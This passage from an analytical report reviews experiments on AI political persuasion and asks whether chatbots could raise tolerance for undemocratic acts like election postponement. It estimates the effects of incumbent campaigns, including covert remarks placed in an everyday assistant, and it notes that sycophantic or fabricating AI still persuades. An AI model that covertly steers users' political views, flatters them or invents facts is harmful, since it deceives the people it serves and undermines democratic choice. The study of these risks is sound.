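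## Which causes of tolerance AI messages can change

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI messages make people more willing to let an incumbent postpone an election, pack a court or reverse a result. Researchers have measured how AI changes opinions on policy, feelings about opponents and belief in election rumours. Separate studies, mostly without AI, have measured how these attitudes and beliefs affect tolerance for undemocratic acts. Any answer has to combine the two kinds of study, so it is much less certain than the findings of either.

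### The nearest tests

AI experiments have covered court-packing, but only as one policy question among many. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, including whether the United States should expand the Supreme Court. They took their questions from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of debates with AI, and chose topics on which people had often changed their minds. Texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Texts by a small open model changed opinions by 0.30 SD more after the model was trained on persuasive arguments.

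These figures are averages over all ten issues, including the future of the penny and the value of space exploration, so we can learn little from them about courts. The Supreme Court question also didn't mention an incumbent, so someone could favor a larger Court under the next president without excusing anything the current one has done.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, came closer to measuring tolerance. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one of the two parties. The researchers randomly varied whether this was the participant's own party and whether the chatbot agreed with the participant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their support for undemocratic practices by their own party against the other.

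People who talked to an agreeable opponent had a 5.3-point smaller gap in the warmth they felt toward the two parties than people who talked to an agreeable member of their own party. But support for undemocratic practices was about the same after all four kinds of conversation.

Kim and colleagues point out that few participants gave such practices more than 20 points out of 100, so support could not fall much. It had plenty of room to rise, which is what an incumbent would want, but none of the chatbots argued for breaking the rules. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment would not have detected a change that all four conversations produced equally.

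One experiment tentatively suggests that arguing with AI might unintentionally weaken people's commitment to democracy. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue about a political issue with a chatbot and another 58 write an essay on their own. Among those who defended their own opinion, support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 SD in the chatbot group relative to the essay group.

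This may well be chance. The essay group was tiny, and the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory. Before the task, 44% of answers were already at the top of the scale, so the measure could detect a fall more easily than a rise. Participants returned two weeks later for a second session, whose topics included Supreme Court expansion. Across both sessions, people who had defended their own opinion against the chatbot showed no measurable change in support for democratic norms.

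### Changed opinions and unchanged feelings

AI can change people's minds about a policy without changing how they regard those who disagree with them. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4 to argue against participants' views on immigration or on how teachers should handle their own political opinions in class. The messages moved policy views by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points and made participants more willing to vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position.

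The researchers also measured "democratic reciprocity", or seeing people who disagree as reasonable and worthy of respect, and found weaker and less consistent effects. It rose measurably only after conversations about schools, in which the AI had often argued for tolerating diversity, so those participants had heard a direct argument for the attitude that changed. The measure also doesn't capture support for opponents' rights, since a person can find her opponents unreasonable and still insist that their votes count.

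Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found a similar split between positions on issues and attitudes towards opponents. His chatbots tried to move people towards the middle on American support for Ukraine in one experiment and on immigration in another. The first experiment, with 811 people, reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still detectable a month later, but feelings towards opponents changed little. The second reduced polarisation by about 10 points, but so did a plain list of the same arguments and a human persuader working for a bonus. The conversations made no measurable difference to how much of a dollar participants gave to someone on the other side. In *Beyond argumentation*, a chatbot that prompted people to spell out their supporting arguments also moderated extreme positions on gun regulation.

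An incumbent therefore can't count on policy arguments to weaken people's commitment to democracy. In Graham and Svolik's scoring model, though, the incumbent doesn't need to weaken that commitment as long as the arguments make their policies more attractive.

### Election rumours and conspiracy theories

AI can also change factual beliefs, including beliefs about fraud. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could protect people from false rumours by refuting them in advance (prebunking), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. They surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election, and 4,385 of them again about a week after it.

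About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an AI-written article. For half of the participants, the AI refuted rumours about either illegal voting by non-citizens or errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people still being registered, while for the other half it covered a neutral topic. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours.

| Outcome (0–10 scale) | Effect just after prebunking | Effect after the election |
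|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours that the AI refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The prebunking had a larger effect on rumours that the AI hadn't mentioned, probably because participants had just read two articles promoting the rumours it had mentioned. Those articles would have undone some of the prebunking. In the group that received no prebunking, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points after people read the articles.

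Lasting changes in confidence in the national count were much harder to produce. Once people knew that Donald Trump had won, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to other voters', six times the immediate effect of the prebunking. The prebunking did not measurably change people's confidence that their own ballots, or those in their county, would be counted correctly.

AI can weaken more firmly held beliefs too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and found that a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory substantially reduced their belief. Linegar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI produced large and lasting reductions in belief in various conspiracy theories.

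A campaign that alleges fraud would need AI to strengthen beliefs about fraud, and AI that can weaken those beliefs can't necessarily strengthen them. The chatbots that refuted rumours had accurate information to draw on. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to invent information was about as persuasive as one that wasn't, so the truth may not be much of an advantage. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Rathje and others which found that sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and agrees with them, makes people's attitudes more extreme and makes them more overconfident. If an incumbent's supporters already suspect fraud, a chatbot might only need to agree with them to strengthen that suspicion.

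### Going through the causes

The case is clearest for policy views. Ana, the invented voter from the scoring model, stood at 6 on a tax scale from 0 to 10. She deserted the court-packing incumbent because the dividing line between the candidates was at 6.5. If a chatbot moved her to 6.6, she would return to the incumbent without changing her mind about courts. That shift equals 6 points on a 100-point scale, less than the average effect of 9.4 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It might fade before the election, though. If only 40 percent of a 9.4-point shift remained after a month, Ana would end up just below 6.4 and desert again.

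An incumbent could also win Ana back by making the challenger look worse. If she thought the challenger stood at 2 instead of 3, the dividing line would fall to 5.7, and she would stay with the incumbent. Kim and colleagues found that AI can change how far away the other party seems. After talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, people saw that party's views as 11.3 points closer to their own, on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party. A month later the difference was 4.6 points, which could not be distinguished from chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. A campaign would need the opposite effect, a chatbot that makes opponents seem further away.

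Short written corrections have reduced people's fear that their opponents would break democratic rules and, in several experiments, have also reduced tolerance for undemocratic acts. A chatbot could presumably deliver the same information. But when Dias and colleagues showed people false statistics that made their opponents look worse, people believed the statistics without becoming more tolerant of undemocratic acts.

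Party loyalty matters at least as much as policy, but AI has much less effect on it. Chatbots barely changed Americans' choice between Harris and Trump or their feelings about the parties. The conversations in Kim and colleagues' study changed feelings by a few points, but the differences had disappeared a month later. A campaign might do better when a candidate is new to electoral politics, as Mark Carney was in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

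Party cues work differently because they depend on who is speaking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that claimed to belong to the participant's party and disagreed with her did not moderate her opinion. Only 54 percent of people in that group noticed that it had mostly disagreed, and they tended to doubt that it represented the party accurately. An incumbent has little need for a chatbot to deliver party cues, since supporters can already learn their leader's position from the evening news. AI could help by faking agreement among ordinary supporters, but nobody has measured whether that changes opinions about an undemocratic act.

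Perceptions of whether an act is undemocratic matter most among people who would object to it if they thought it was. Politicians' justifications have changed these perceptions only slightly, except where nobody disputed the justifications or neutral experts supplied them. A chatbot that answered each objection might be more persuasive than a quotation in a news article, and people may take it for a neutral expert. Whether chatbots can change these perceptions is the gap in the evidence that a direct test could fill most easily.

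There is even less evidence on whether AI messages can change how safe people feel. Walter's chatbot changed opinions about aid to Ukraine, but he didn't measure whether people felt less safe, and no poll isolated the effect of Fidesz's AI-generated war videos.

The table gives a judgement for each cause. The second column draws on the experiments described earlier. The last column covers only whether AI can change a cause in the direction an incumbent would want.

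| Cause | How strongly it drives tolerance | What AI has been shown to change | Confidence that AI could help an incumbent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stakes | Strongly | Policy opinions, often by 3 to 10 points out of 100 | High for opinions, untested for tolerance |
| Party loyalty | Strongly | Feelings about parties, by a few points and briefly | Low, at least when voters know the candidates well |
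| Party cues | Strongly | Nothing so far | Low |
| Recognition of the act | Strongly for some voters, little for loyal supporters | No direct test found | Low, but plausible |
| Fear of opponents | Moderately, with conflicting evidence | How distant opponents' views seem, but not fear that they would break the rules | Low to moderate |
| Fraud beliefs | Moderately for postponement, unmeasured for reversal | Belief in election rumours, downwards | Moderate |
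| Belief that democracy is broken | Unclear | Confidence in the national count, slightly and briefly | Low |
| Security | More for policing and courts than for elections | No test found | Very low |

AI seems best at changing opinions on policy and beliefs about facts, and worst at changing attachment to a party. An incumbent's most promising message may therefore be one that promotes a popular tax cut or makes the opposition's plans sound frightening, without mentioning democracy. Voters could then decide for themselves that keeping the incumbent in office is worth tolerating undemocratic acts.

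### An illustrative estimate

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: getting voters to engage with a chatbot, and getting them to accept its message. Tolerance requires a third, because the new belief has to change what people think of the incumbent's act. A rough estimate multiplies the three:

change in tolerance = reach × change in belief × link

Reach is the share of adults who receive the message. The change in belief is the average shift among those adults, in standard deviations (SDs). The link is how many SDs tolerance rises when the belief rises by one SD.

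Suppose a government with 10 million adult citizens postpones an election, and half of them would accept the delay. To convince more people that the voter rolls are full of errors, the government uses a state service to draw 30 percent of adults into an open conversation on the subject. Suppose the conversation strengthens their belief by 0.36 SD. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found an effect of that size for a single open conversation about basic income. The average belief among all adults then rises by 0.108 SD (30 percent of 0.36).

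If the link is 0.3, average tolerance rises by 0.032 SD. If answers follow a bell curve and the population is evenly split on the delay, each shift of 0.01 SD moves about 0.4 percent of people from rejecting it to accepting it. The campaign would therefore raise acceptance by about 1.3 percentage points, or 130,000 people.

The next table varies the inputs. Its last three columns show the rise in acceptance, in percentage points, for a weak, medium and strong link.

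| Campaign | Reach | Change in belief | Link of 0.1 | Link of 0.3 | Link of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversations, found through advertisements | 1% | 0.36 SD | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Covert remarks in an everyday assistant | 30% | 0.057 SD | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Open conversations, through a state service | 30% | 0.36 SD | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The first row's reach is close to the share of people who responded when Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on social media. The second row assumes that half of all adults use the assistant and 60 percent of those users see the covert remarks. The third row's assumption favors the incumbent, since no government is known to have drawn nearly a third of its citizens into political conversations with a chatbot.

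The estimated change in belief may also be too high, because few Americans have firm views on basic income. If beliefs about the voter rolls were as hard to change as the choice between Harris and Trump, a conversation might move them by only 0.035 SD, and the 1.3-point effect would shrink to about 0.13 points. The effect would also be smaller if 10 percent of people accepted the delay at first instead of 50. The same rise in average tolerance would then add about 0.6 points instead of 1.3, because fewer people would be close to changing sides.

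The link is the weakest part of the estimate because nobody has measured it for any of the three acts in a form that fits the formula. Researchers have measured reach and changes in belief, though for other topics. Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents lowered tolerance in some experiments but not in others, and experiments on fraud messages also gave mixed results. The link may be zero, and then every figure in the last three columns would be zero too, however many people the campaign reaches.

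Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half the population changes its belief about the voter rolls by 0.2 SD but would never accept a postponement, whatever it believed. In the other half, the link between belief and tolerance is 0.6, but these people already believe the rolls are full of errors, so their belief doesn't change. The average change in belief is 0.1 SD and the average link is 0.3, so the formula gives a rise in tolerance of 0.03 SD. The true rise is zero, because the people who changed their belief are not the ones whose tolerance depends on it. This could easily happen with fraud claims, since an incumbent's loyal supporters tend to believe them first.

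The estimate could also be too low, because a chatbot might persuade people to accept a postponement or stay away from a protest without changing any of the beliefs in the formula. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI conversations increased petition-signing and donations to charity. The effects on attitudes showed no sign of a correlation with the effects on behaviour. All eight strategies designed to change behaviour also worked better than the strategy that had been best at changing attitudes. A campaign that simply asked people to stay at home might therefore achieve more than the estimate suggests, although the experiments tested persuading people to act, which may be different from persuading them not to.

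One experiment could replace most of this arithmetic. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that defended a postponement by their own party, then ask whether they accepted the postponement and whether they would protest. The researchers would still have to find out how many people would talk to such a chatbot outside a survey.

### When a small effect could be enough

Even an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election. Suppose an incumbent party has 52 percent of the vote, then packs a court and loses 3.5 points, as candidates with undemocratic positions did in Graham and Svolik's most realistic contests. It would fall to 48.5 percent and lose. It could win without persuading anyone who already opposed it, by keeping slightly more than 1.5 of those 3.5 points, or less than half of the voters it would otherwise lose.

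An incumbent's supporters are also the people a campaign can reach most easily. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, and most willing to have a conversation like that again. In Poland, Bor and Mazepus found that justifications worked only when they came from a person's favourite party. A campaign aimed at supporters, who matter most to the incumbent, could therefore have a larger effect on them than the average effect across the whole population.

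Protests can depend on small numbers too. In the hypothetical city from the first section, a protest against a suspended election succeeded if 1,000 people came. If 1,020 people are ready to protest, an incumbent can survive by persuading 21 of them to stay at home, but keeping 21 at home makes no difference if 3,000 are ready. Small effects are decisive only near such a threshold, and an incumbent can't know in advance whether a protest will be near one. The same is true of elections. Brazil's 2022 presidential election was close enough for a one-point effect to matter, but Hungary's 2026 election was not nearly that close.

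Opponents can also use AI, and they can warn voters about it. Chatbots for both sides changed opinions in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so two equally skilled campaigns that reached the same voters might roughly cancel each other out. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning beforehand helped participants resist a chatbot that tried to change their views. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias also weakened persuasion, but left most of the effect in place.

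But the two sides rarely reach the same voters. An incumbent's supporters may never open the opposition's chatbot, and a government that controls the networks can slow or block it. The incumbent may also have an advantage in timing, because it knows when it will announce a postponement and its opponents have to guess.

Opponents often know which excuse an incumbent will use. Trump and Bolsonaro both alleged fraud long before they lost, which left time to refute the claims in advance. Linegar and colleagues found that a plain article reduced belief in rumours about as well as a chatbot, although few participants read the article, so the study could have missed a small difference. An opposition that can't get people to talk to a chatbot could still print such an article as a leaflet or read it out on the radio.
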